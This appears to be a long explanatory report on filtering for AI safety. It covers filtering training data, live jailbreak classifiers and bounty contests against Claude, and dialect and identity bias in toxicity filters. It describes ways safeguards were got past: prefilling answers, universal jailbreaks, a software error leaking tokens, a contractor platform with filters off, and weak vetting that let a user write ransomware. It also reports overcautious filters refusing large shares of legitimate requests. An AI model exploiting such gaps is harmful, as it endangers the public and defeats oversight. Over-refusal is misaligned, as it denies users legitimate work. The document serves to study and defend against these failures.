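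Even when a filter works perfectly, a model can also learn to give harmful answers by reversing harmless facts in its training data. *Beyond Safe Data* tested this in an artificial world of invented facts about drugs. Statements such as "drug B leads to heart failure" counted as harmless, because patients need to know about side effects. Naming a drug in answer to a request for a way to cause heart failure counted as harmful. The researchers removed every harmful statement and trained a small model on the rest. The model refused direct requests, but it gave harmful answers to 31% of them when the researchers supplied the first word of the answer. After some retraining on harmless data, the figure was 43%.

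Removing every mention of a harmful outcome brought both figures close to zero, but it also lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%. The keyword filter in the biology experiment was closer to this second version, since it removed most documents that used the subject's vocabulary, harmless or not. The filter's success may therefore depend on how much material on a subject a developer can do without, as well as on the subject being factual.

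Another difficulty is that O'Brien and colleagues describe knowledge as both precise and confined to a small share of documents. Propensities such as rudeness are imprecise and common across the web, so a filter leaves many examples behind. The existing experiments can't show which property matters. A fact that appears on millions of pages might be as hard to filter as rudeness, and an unusual form of abuse found on only a few forums might be easy. Hacking skill doesn't fit well as either knowledge or a propensity, because a model can probably build much of it from ordinary programming.

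The hypothesis also doesn't explain why filtering would make a model worse than no filtering, as it did in some of Maini and colleagues' tests and against O'Brien and colleagues' example prompts. Poor recognition of harm might explain this, but neither study measured both recognition and resistance to attack in the same models while changing only the harmful text. Filtering to remove knowledge also doesn't always leave refusals intact, as Rathi and Radford's document-filtered model shows.

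An experiment to settle this would train models on a collection containing two invented sets of facts and two invented habits, such as a distinctive way of insulting people. One set of facts and one habit would appear in a few thousand dedicated documents, and the others would be scattered in single sentences across millions of pages. The researchers would filter out each of the four in turn with the same recall, and remove an equal amount of random text from a comparison model's training data. After identical post-training, they would measure recognition, refusals of plain requests, and resistance to both jailbreaks and retraining. They would need to score compliance and correctness separately, because a model that agrees to help with a weapon but gives useless instructions fails differently from one that gives accurate instructions.

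If O'Brien and colleagues are right about knowledge, filtering should protect better against both sets of facts than against either habit. If concentration matters more, filtering should protect against the facts and the habit in dedicated documents but fail against the scattered ones. The comparison model would show how much of any loss in recognition came from having less text. Repeating the experiment with different amounts of leaked material would show whether a few harmful examples are enough to teach recognition. If they are, a developer could filter heavily and add back a small, labelled set.

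## Blocked users and missed attacks in live filtering

A false positive in a live filter immediately affects a particular person. For example, a nursing student asks how a toxin stops the heart, and the answer breaks off halfway. She can reword the question, try another company's chatbot or open a textbook, so one block usually delays her by only a few minutes. But if the filter blocks most of her questions about her subject, the service is of little use to her.

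The harm from a false negative depends largely on whether the attacker can repeat it. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of attacks, and an attacker needs answers to ten questions. The first filter misses attacks at random, so the attacker needs about 100 attempts per question, or 1,000 in all, and about 990 of them trigger a flag that the company can investigate. The second misses only one type of attack, which makes up 1% of the attacks in the test. Someone who discovers that type gets all ten answers without triggering another flag, and can pass the method on. The second filter therefore gives much less protection, although both have 99% recall.

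Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks, methods that get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a subject. They argue that a novice trying to make a weapon needs correct help with many steps and can't tell when an answer is wrong, so a method that works only occasionally isn't enough.

The researchers illustrate this with a simple model of a project in which every step has to succeed. Someone using an unguarded language model has a 95% chance of completing each step. With the filter running, that person gets a full answer 60% of the time and a partial one 40% of the time. A partial answer gives only a 50% chance of success, so the average chance per step falls to 77%. For a project with 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from about 8% to about 2 in a million. For someone who needs help with only one step, it falls from 95% to 77%. The researchers warn that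 the model is unrealistic in several ways. For example, real attackers could recover from a failed step by asking more questions.

The one-step case matters because some attackers already have most of the skills they need. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's assessment of its risks, that a single conversation could greatly help a group stuck at only one or two points. A filter that prevents universal jailbreaks might stop most novices but do little against such a group.

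### A filter that refused 44% of traffic

To find out whether a universal jailbreak existed, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 outsiders to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 took an active part. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. The researchers estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

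The researchers compared each answer with what an unguarded model would have written. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half as much detail, although nine answered more than six at that level. No report answered more than five questions with the same level of detail as the unguarded model, and the best participant answered six across all their reports. The researchers think many of the high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest.

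However, the filter was a prototype with very strict settings, and it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Few people would pay for a chatbot that refused so often. The contest showed that a filter could withstand thousands of hours of attack if the company disregarded false positives, but it did not show whether a filter practical for everyday use would do as well.

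### How better classifiers reduce both errors

After the contest, the researchers wrote a much fuller description of what the filter should allow, trained the classifiers on more varied examples and reset the thresholds. A new filter for the same weapons had a false-positive rate of about 1.7% on Claude.ai traffic. On a sample of prompts from the contest, a model with only its ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to about 14%. Adding the prototype filter reduced this to 0.5%, and the new filter reduced it further. However, the participants had written their prompts to beat the prototype, and nobody had yet seriously tried to beat the new filter.

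The best-known figures in the paper come from another version, which covers only chemical weapons. The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and chose the one that caught the most attacks within three limits on false positives:

- on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, the false-positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points over the unguarded model
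- on single questions from WildChat, it could be at most 5%
- on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, it could rise by at most 5 percentage points

The resulting system blocked over 95% of attacks that used techniques missing from its training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. On 5,000 real conversations, the filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. With so few cases, the true increase could easily be between about 0.2 and 0.55 points. Running the classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

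When a filter cuts an answer off partway through, it can still miss harmful content, because the user has already read the beginning. In a test on 10,000 answers, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 1.17% of all attempts the user would have received harmful information before the answer stopped. The system therefore stopped about 95.5% of attacks in time.

Changing a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce both. The researchers trained the filter partly on examples based on a list of permitted subjects, which included the chemistry of cooking, batteries and forensic science. When they left these examples out, the filter caught far fewer attacks at the same level of false positives. Including them improved performance against attacks by more than 40%. If a classifier has learned to give ordinary chemistry low scores, a lower threshold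 can catch more attacks without blocking more harmless requests. Using a larger language model as the classifier had a similar effect.

### Judging the answer with the question

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues retested the design that uses separate classifiers for questions and answers, and found attacks that could get past it. They compared it with the three newer systems described earlier: the classifier that reads the whole exchange, a two-stage version of that classifier, and the production version, which runs a probe first and, if the probe flags the exchange, combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's.

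Paid testers tried to get each system to answer eight forbidden questions. The table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that, on more than five of the eight questions, got at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The computing figures are relative to the oldest design.

| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
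|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Reading the whole exchange roughly halved both refusals and the rate of vulnerabilities, but it took 50% more computation. Refusals probably fell because context can also show that an alarming answer is harmless. Splitting the work into two stages, together with newer models and more efficient software, then cut computation by a factor of more than five with almost no change in either error rate.

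The final change was less clearly an improvement in accuracy. The system with the probe refuses about 500 exchanges per million, compared with 360 for the earlier two-stage filter. Its rate of vulnerabilities was lower, but testers found only one in 198,000 queries. If the two systems had been equally weak, testers would still have found one or none about half the time. The change did clearly reduce cost, by another factor of eight.

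There is better evidence that the newer designs are stronger than the oldest one, though it is still based on small numbers. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the oldest system's rate. The comparison isn't exact, because the systems protected different versions of Claude and the researchers changed the questions and payments partway through.

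Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. That comparison exaggerates the benefit of the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design with their own training data and thresholds, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so most of the fall came from something other than the new design. The 0.38% and 0.05% figures also measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals on a sample of conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of traffic flagged during a month when the new filter ran without blocking anyone.

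The refusal rates on real traffic also show how much the choice of test data matters. The researchers set the first two systems in the table to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but on Anthropic's own traffic, the old design refused nearly twice as much as the newer one.

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. They needed 30 hours to find its one high-risk vulnerability, which did not get answers to all eight questions. They had found four attacks on the old design that did get all eight answers, after an average of 27 hours each. When paid testers tried the two-stage filter without the probe, they found no method that got answers to every question as full as an unguarded model's. But experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. So when paid testers find no universal jailbreak, a more determined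 group might still find one. Mowshowitz similarly concludes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that AISI, the British government institute, is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources.

Some successful attacks also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that could get past the old design and found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. Someone using such an attack to plan a weapon would get many wrong answers and might not notice. The gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

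A company can often fix a miss faster than it can retrain a model. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic had learned of one universal jailbreak through its reward programme by the time Claude Opus 4 came out. It patched the jailbreak and paid the finder $25,000. Anthropic also hires outside firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login details. The harm from a missed attack therefore depends on how quickly the company hears about it. If 10 people use a jailbreak once each day, they will use it 30 times if the fix takes three days, and 600 times if it takes two months.

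### Biologists and security professionals

An average refusal rate is a poor guide to how often a filter blocks specialists, who ask the questions it is most likely to mistake for attacks. Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical weapons filter on 1,000 harmless chats about chemistry. The model itself refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase in refusals on ordinary traffic. The filter was wrong on 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU and 26% of those from GPQA, a much harder test written by experts.

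An overall cap can easily hide errors like these. If one exchange in a thousand involved chemistry as hard as GPQA's, wrongly blocking 26% of those exchanges would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the whole service's refusal rate. An operator that wants to protect research chemists needs a separate cap for questions like theirs. Newer filters may need one too, since Cunningham and colleagues report that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

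Anthropic accepted a very high rate of false positives in biology when it released Claude Fable 5 in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch. It did so because it believed the model could give a malicious user abilities available nowhere else, and because it found dual-use research hard to tell from misuse.

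When Fable 5's filter blocks a question, the system passes it to a less capable model, so the user loses less than with an outright refusal. A patient asking about a blood test would probably still get a useful answer. A scientist using Fable 5 because weaker models can't do the work would lose much more. Anthropic says the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the filter. Compared with that delay, biologists lost little from the broad filter, and everyone else got access earlier.

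In August, Anthropic replaced the filter with a more precise one. Staff rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the new filter sent about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model. The change should mostly help doctors, nurses and people asking about symptoms, test results and schoolwork. The filter still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

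Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally caught dangerous requests, but its announcement gives no figure for missed attacks. The 85% reduction alone therefore doesn't show whether the classifier improved or the company accepted more risk. The rewritten rules and new training suggest that at least part of the reduction came from a better classifier, as with the list of permitted chemistry.

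Ordinary users can also lose access because of fears about missed attacks. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes how this happened with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different levels of protection. After Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told US officials that the models might be open to jailbreaks, the government barred all foreign nationals from using them. To comply, Anthropic cut off every customer. A company deciding how much to spend on preventing misses should count such losses too, since the response to a suspected weakness can shut out far more people than the filter does.

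Security professionals have the same problem as biologists, because testing a system's defences involves much of the same work as breaking into it. Helton, a security practitioner, titled a blog post *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, a play on the kind of message these users see. Blocking them also weakens security if they then find fewer flaws before criminals do.

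### Exemptions for vetted users

Companies have responded by relaxing their filters for some professionals. OpenAI concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its usual safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims. It offers selected institutions a less restricted service after reviewing their biosafety and security controls. Anthropic exempts some users from its weapons classifiers after manually checking that their organisation is legitimate, follows its policies and protects its information. It has since added the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to several Claude models with looser biology safeguards.

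Vetting works partly by lowering the base rate of harmful requests. If these are ten times rarer among approved users than among the public, the operator can justify a higher threshold for blocking approved users' requests. But a miss may do more damage in this group. The example of the one-step project suggests that a trained biologist with a laboratory can do more with one good answer than a novice can. A developer should lower the safeguards only if the drop in the base rate outweighs the added harm from each miss.

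The calculation also depends on how good the vetting is. Helton went through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, a similar scheme for security work, and found that the checks were not robust. Once approved, Helton could use Claude Opus 4.7 to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. That is one person's experience, and security teams sometimes have legitimate reasons to write such programs. But an attacker who can get approval with a plausible story has an easier route through the scheme than through the public service.

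Stricter checks would exclude more people with good reasons for access. OpenAI's scheme is for institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, so it excludes independent researchers and small laboratories without one. They may do the same work as approved users, but they have no employer to vouch for them. Excluding them is a false positive at the application stage, and it affects every question they ask afterward.

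### Traffic that the filter never checked

Recall measured on a test set applies only to traffic that passes through the filter. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons never ran on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and give feedback on its answers. In the eleven months between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 people, most of whom could ask whatever they liked, had around 133 million exchanges there.

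The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the records of what the classifiers would have flagged. Outside companies, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors. In its August 2026 risk report, which Constantin quotes, Anthropic admits that many of these companies' checks would not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. It also thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them. Mowshowitz gives the same figures from his own reading of the risk report.

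After finding the gap, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent on the platforms during the period. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Anthropic's own staff had produced 757 of them, 378 came from exercises in which contractors were supposed to attack the model, and 62 came from neither group. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company fixed the setting and found no evidence of misuse, but said similar gaps might exist.

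The review is reassuring, but it can't prove that nothing happened, because the model that did the reading can make mistakes. The review also covered only what people wrote, and some attacks are easier to recognise once the target model has begun to answer, which is why Cunningham and colleagues built their newer filters. A request written to look innocent might therefore have escaped the review.

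Losing the records mattered, not just losing the blocks. When a live filter misses an attack, investigators may still find it later and close the account. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes misuse, including biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. On the contractor platforms, dangerous requests triggered no alarm and were not listed for human review, so staff had to search the raw conversations months later.

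A gap in a filter's coverage does more harm than the average catch rate suggests. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the attacks it screens, but 1% of traffic bypasses it. The overall catch rate falls only to about 94% if attacks are spread evenly across traffic, but it falls to zero if attackers learn about the gap and use it every time. The gap then works like a universal jailbreak, except that the attacker needs no skill with prompts.

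Other faults have let people around Anthropic's filters. During the contest run by Sharma and colleagues, one report seemed to contain answers to all ten questions. The classifier had flagged the answers, but an error in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after each flag. Mowshowitz describes another case from the risk report, in which a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted access to a powerful model called Mythos Preview. In that case the company could check the records, and it judged the risk to be low. Mowshowitz writes that if someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance that they had avoided them rather than fooled them.

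Operators can guard against these failures more effectively by sending known harmful requests through every route to the model, including internal ones, and confirming that the filter blocks and records each one. This test takes little effort and would have revealed a failure on the contractor platforms on the first day. Better thresholds would not have prevented any of these failures.

### Counting mistakes through appeals

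Social media companies have used automated filters on far more text than chatbot makers have, and their users can contest the results. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain a removal and offer a free way to challenge it. Platforms covered by these rules must also publish how many complaints they receive, how many decisions they reverse, and the estimated error rates of their automated tools.

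The share of appeals that succeed depends on who appeals and how carefully the platform looks again, so it can differ from the error rate, the share of removals that were mistakes. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly. The writers of 60 harmless posts and 40 harmful ones appeal, and the platform restores 50 of the harmless posts. Half of the appeals succeed and 5% of the removed posts are restored, but 15% of the removals were mistakes. To estimate the error rate, a platform would have to review a random sample of all removals, including those that nobody appealed.

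In January 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, decided that its filters were making too many mistakes. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals the month before may have been wrong, which implies a precision of 80% to 90%. It announced that its systems would remove a post only at a much higher level of confidence. They would keep searching for serious offences such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, but for less serious ones the company would generally wait for a user to report the post.

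Meta later reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic material rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed part of the increase to people posting more such material, so the higher thresholds may not explain all of it. The figures are Meta's own, but operators rarely publish what happened to both kinds of error after they raised their thresholds.

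Meta's precision was already very high compared with that of a weapons filter. If one exchange in 100,000 were harmful, a filter with 99% recall that flagged 0.05% of traffic would have a precision of about 2%. Meta can demand more confidence because one missed insult does limited damage and because other people who see the post can report it. In a private conversation with a chatbot, usually only the attacker sees a missed attack.

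## Whose text and whose requests are wrongly flagged

Harm classifiers make more mistakes about some groups than about others. For example, they are more likely to flag harmless text that mentions gay or transgender people, or that uses African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. When a curation filter has this fault, the model learns less from and about these groups. A live filter with the same fault blocks more of their requests.

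### How identity and dialect come to look harmful

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) trace the problem to the labelled examples used to train toxicity classifiers. Much online abuse targets minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in the toxic examples. Annotators are also often unfamiliar with African American English and mistake it for abuse.

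If the word "gay" appeared in 10% of the toxic comments in a training set and 1% of the harmless ones, a simple classifier would multiply the odds that a comment is toxic by ten whenever it contained the word. A comment that otherwise had a 5% chance of being toxic (odds of 1 to 19) would then get a score of about 34% (odds of 10 to 19). The classifier would raise the score in the same way on a forum where gay people talk about their lives, even though the word is no sign of abuse there.

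Better instructions can prevent some of the labelling mistakes. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as others to be labelled offensive. When the researchers told labellers a tweet's likely dialect, the labellers were significantly less likely to call it offensive.

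Classifiers also need harmless examples of the words they misjudge. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2021 test of four hate-speech classifiers on harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, which are insults that a group has adopted for itself. The classifiers got only about 18% to 40% of these right but handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues attribute the difference to training data that contains plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly uses of slurs.

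### What the C4 word list removed

C4, the web collection described earlier, excludes every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared the collection with and without this filter. The filter removed 42% of pages classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English.

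In a large sample of removed pages, only about 31% belonged to groups of pages with mainly sexual content. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Of all the identities tested, mentions of sexual orientations were the most likely to be filtered out. In a small sample of removed pages, the researchers judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be harmless.

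The dialect figures are less certain than they look, because the tool that assigned the dialects was trained on tweets. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) applied the same tool to C4 and had native speakers of African American English check some of the results. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the tool rated 50% to 60% likely to be in it, but in only 23% of those rated more than 90% likely. Many of the other texts in the higher-rated group were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The 42% therefore partly reflects how the word list treated spam.

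Newer filters have a similar bias. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the English associated with White Americans. Most were less likely to remove transcripts of everyday speech than tweets or song lyrics, but few such transcripts are available online.

The dialect is rare in training data mainly because the web pages contained little of it before filtering. It made up about 0.11% of C4's pages before the word list was applied and 0.07% afterwards. This scarcity makes filtering mistakes more harmful, because the model has few other pages to learn the dialect from.

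### Men, women and two kinds of filter

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, measured how often filters removed mentions of named people from samples of the web. They grouped the people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", a category that includes minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions that five of the filters removed.

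| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

The word list and the FastText classifier removed mentions of women about two to three times as often as mentions of men, but both removed only a small share of mentions. Part of the difference may be correct filtering, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women removed. The last two filters, which select for writing quality rather than safety, removed far more text and affected men more. A developer worried about representation should check quality filters as well as harm filters,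 and shouldn't expect both to be biased against the same group.

### What the filtered models lost

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested how such losses affect a model by training models with 1.4 billion parameters on filtered versions of C4. Removing documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 on Perspective API left 85%, 57% and 22% of the collection, respectively. Longpre and colleagues kept only 61% of C4 at the looser threshold of 0.3, so thresholds for this classifier don't carry over from one study to another.

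With the strictest filter, the model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on those about actresses. Among the ethnic groups tested, the unfiltered model did best on sentences about Hispanic Americans, but filtering harmed performance on those sentences most. Filtering also harmed performance more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in White-aligned English. The unfiltered model's perplexity was already about twice as high on the African American English tweets.

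A biased classifier can also mislead developers about whether the filter worked. After the strictest filtering, Perspective API still rated the model's continuations of African American English tweets as more toxic than its continuations of White-aligned tweets. Human raters found little toxicity in either and no clear difference between them. When the model continued ordinary web text, 30% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 for toxicity contained the word "gay". A developer who kept tightening the filter to lower the score could remove more and more harmless text about gay people.

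Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in methods that make a trained model less toxic. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Another method, at its strongest setting, raised the model's perplexity on African American English from about three times its perplexity on White-aligned English to almost 400 times. No company would release a model that bad, but strengthening any of the methods widened the gap.

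Both studies used models that are tiny by current standards. A larger model might learn a dialect well from the little text that remains, or it might learn a distorted version. Deas and colleagues' annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts they recognised as using African American English were unlikely to be by native speakers. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertising.

### Fewer women in DALL·E 2's pictures

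OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes a similar problem in the training data for its image generator. The company filtered out violent and sexual images before training. It set the thresholds to catch nearly all such images, even if that meant removing many harmless ones, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, most of which broke none of OpenAI's rules.

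To test the filters, OpenAI trained one model on the filtered images and another on the full collection. Asked for "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men. OpenAI then counted words in the image captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original collection showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

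The ratio of "woman" to "man" in the captions fell by only about 9%, which seems too little to explain such a change in the pictures. The ratio may have fallen further for particular kinds of image, or the model may have amplified a small imbalance. Either way, someone counting words before training would have found the imbalance but couldn't have told how much it would affect the pictures.

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. Suppose a collection has 100 photos of cats and 100 of dogs, and a filter leaves 50 cats and 25 dogs. Counting each dog twice restores the balance. To do this without choosing the categories by hand, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered collection, and set

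weight = P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image).

An image that the classifier rates as 80% likely to come from the unfiltered collection gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. OpenAI kept this classifier simple because a more powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of broad categories such as pictures of women. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original values.

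The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) says that for the next version, OpenAI loosened its general filters for sex and violence and combined them with narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation. This kept more data and reduced the bias against images of women. But early versions of DALL·E 3 could still produce sexual images, sometimes without being asked, and most noticeably of women. OpenAI's response included a live filter for the finished images. The card doesn't show how much of the problem came from the looser filters, but women can be harmed both when a filter removes too many pictures of them and when it leaves in too many sexualised ones.

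### Live filters and dialects of English

Researchers can measure bias in a live filter by sending it the same request in different dialects. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used a language model to translate 4,616 image requests from standard American English into five other varieties. The table shows results in three of the six varieties for NSFW-T, an open classifier that screens such requests.

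| Variety of English | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 71.6% |
| African American | 32.4% | 88.1% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 76.1% |

Chicano English is a variety spoken by many Mexican Americans. The false-positive rate hardly changed for Indian English and fell by about half for Jamaican English, so the classifier doesn't penalise all non-standard English. The researchers also added random typos to the standard requests until they differed from the originals by about as much as the dialect versions did. The typos didn't reproduce the effect, which suggests that the classifier was reacting to features of the dialects.

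OpenAI's Moderation API, by contrast, flagged too little. In standard English, it flagged only 0.2% of the harmless requests but caught 30.0% of the harmful ones. It caught fewer harmful requests in African American English (26.9%) and Jamaican English (25.4%), and it also missed more in Bavarian than in standard German, and in Egyptian Arabic than in standard Arabic. On an image service, such a gap mostly helps people who want harmful pictures, but on a forum it would expose speakers of the dialect to more abuse.

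A language model wrote the dialect versions, so they may exaggerate how people write. But *How AI Fails* (2025) supports the finding for African American English. It tested a toxicity classifier on social media posts and found a higher false-positive rate for African American English than for standard English at every threshold except the extremes. Moving a single shared threshold would therefore not remove the difference.

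### Other languages

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages, using hateful sentences and harmless ones with similar wording. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than native speakers at telling the two kinds of sentence apart. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with the Latin alphabet. The gap between the best- and worst-served languages therefore grew as the systems improved.

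They also found that if an operator reports only false positives, a language the system understands badly can appear to be the most fairly treated. A filter that recognises almost nothing in Arabic will rarely block a harmless Arabic message, but it will miss nearly all the abuse. An operator who compares languages should report recall alongside the false-positive rate.

Sabadin and colleagues argue that filters should look for harmful behaviour, such as asking a child to keep a secret, because behaviour varies less between languages than vocabulary does. They haven't tested this, and two of them work for Tuteliq, a company that may benefit from the argument. Training filters on the language in question is a more established remedy. *AfriGuard* (2026) trained small classifiers on English and African-language examples that were competitive with much larger models, though they still worked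 better in English.

### The same people affected twice

Bias at one stage would matter less if the other stage offset it. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran curation filters and live filters on the same English sentences. The table shows the percentage flagged among sentences that mention each group. Every sentence had already triggered at least one curation filter, so the rates are much higher than on ordinary text, but the groups can be compared.

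| Filter | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list (curation) | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Dolma classifier (curation) | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| Llama Guard (live) | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge (live) | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard (live) | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

Like the word list, all three live filters flagged transgender people and women more often, even though the filters come from organisations on different continents. Their decisions also tended to agree with the word list's. A group whose text the list removes from training data may therefore also have more of its requests blocked.

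Some of these differences may come from the sentences rather than the filters, because pornographic pages often use words for women and transgender people. The highest rates were for Central Americans, at 99% for the word list and 96% for Llama Guard. Rates that high may mean many of the sentences came from one kind of page, such as sexual advertising.

Two linguistics students reviewed 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the curation filters flagged and 91.3% of those the live filters flagged. The true error rate is probably lower, because the researchers chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them.

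### Who can see the mistake

A user whose request is blocked can't see that it would have gone through in another dialect. Outsiders can find this out without the company's data by sending paired requests, as Kim and colleagues did. Complaints alone are a poor guide, because people who switch to standard English to get an answer may never complain. Xu and colleagues warn that having to switch is itself a harm and may drive some speakers away.

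Bias in training data is harder to find. A person who writes in African American English may get worse answers without knowing why, and has no single decision to appeal. Dodge and colleagues could audit C4 only because versions filtered with and without the word list were available. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that most developers now publish neither their filtering code nor its results. A developer can still run this kind of audit privately by comparing removal rates across dialects and identities before training begins.

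### Separate thresholds

An operator can set a different threshold for each dialect so that the false-positive rates match. We can roughly estimate the effect on recall from Kim and colleagues' figures if we assume that the scores of harmless and harmful requests in each dialect follow bell curves of equal width. If the operator raised the threshold for African American English until the false-positive rate fell to 15.6%, recall would be about 73%, slightly better than in standard English. The same change for Chicano English would lower recall to about 44%.

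The classifier separates harmful from harmless requests about equally well in African American and standard English, but it gives requests in African American English higher harm scores overall. A separate threshold corrects this. The classifier is much worse at telling the two kinds of request apart in Chicano English. A separate threshold there only exchanges false positives for misses, so speakers of that dialect need a better classifier.

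Separate thresholds for each dialect also require the operator to identify the dialect, which is error-prone and involves guessing at people's ethnicity. In live use, attackers could write in whichever dialect had the most lenient threshold. Separate thresholds for each language avoid most of the guessing about ethnicity, but attackers can still translate their requests into the language with the most lenient threshold.

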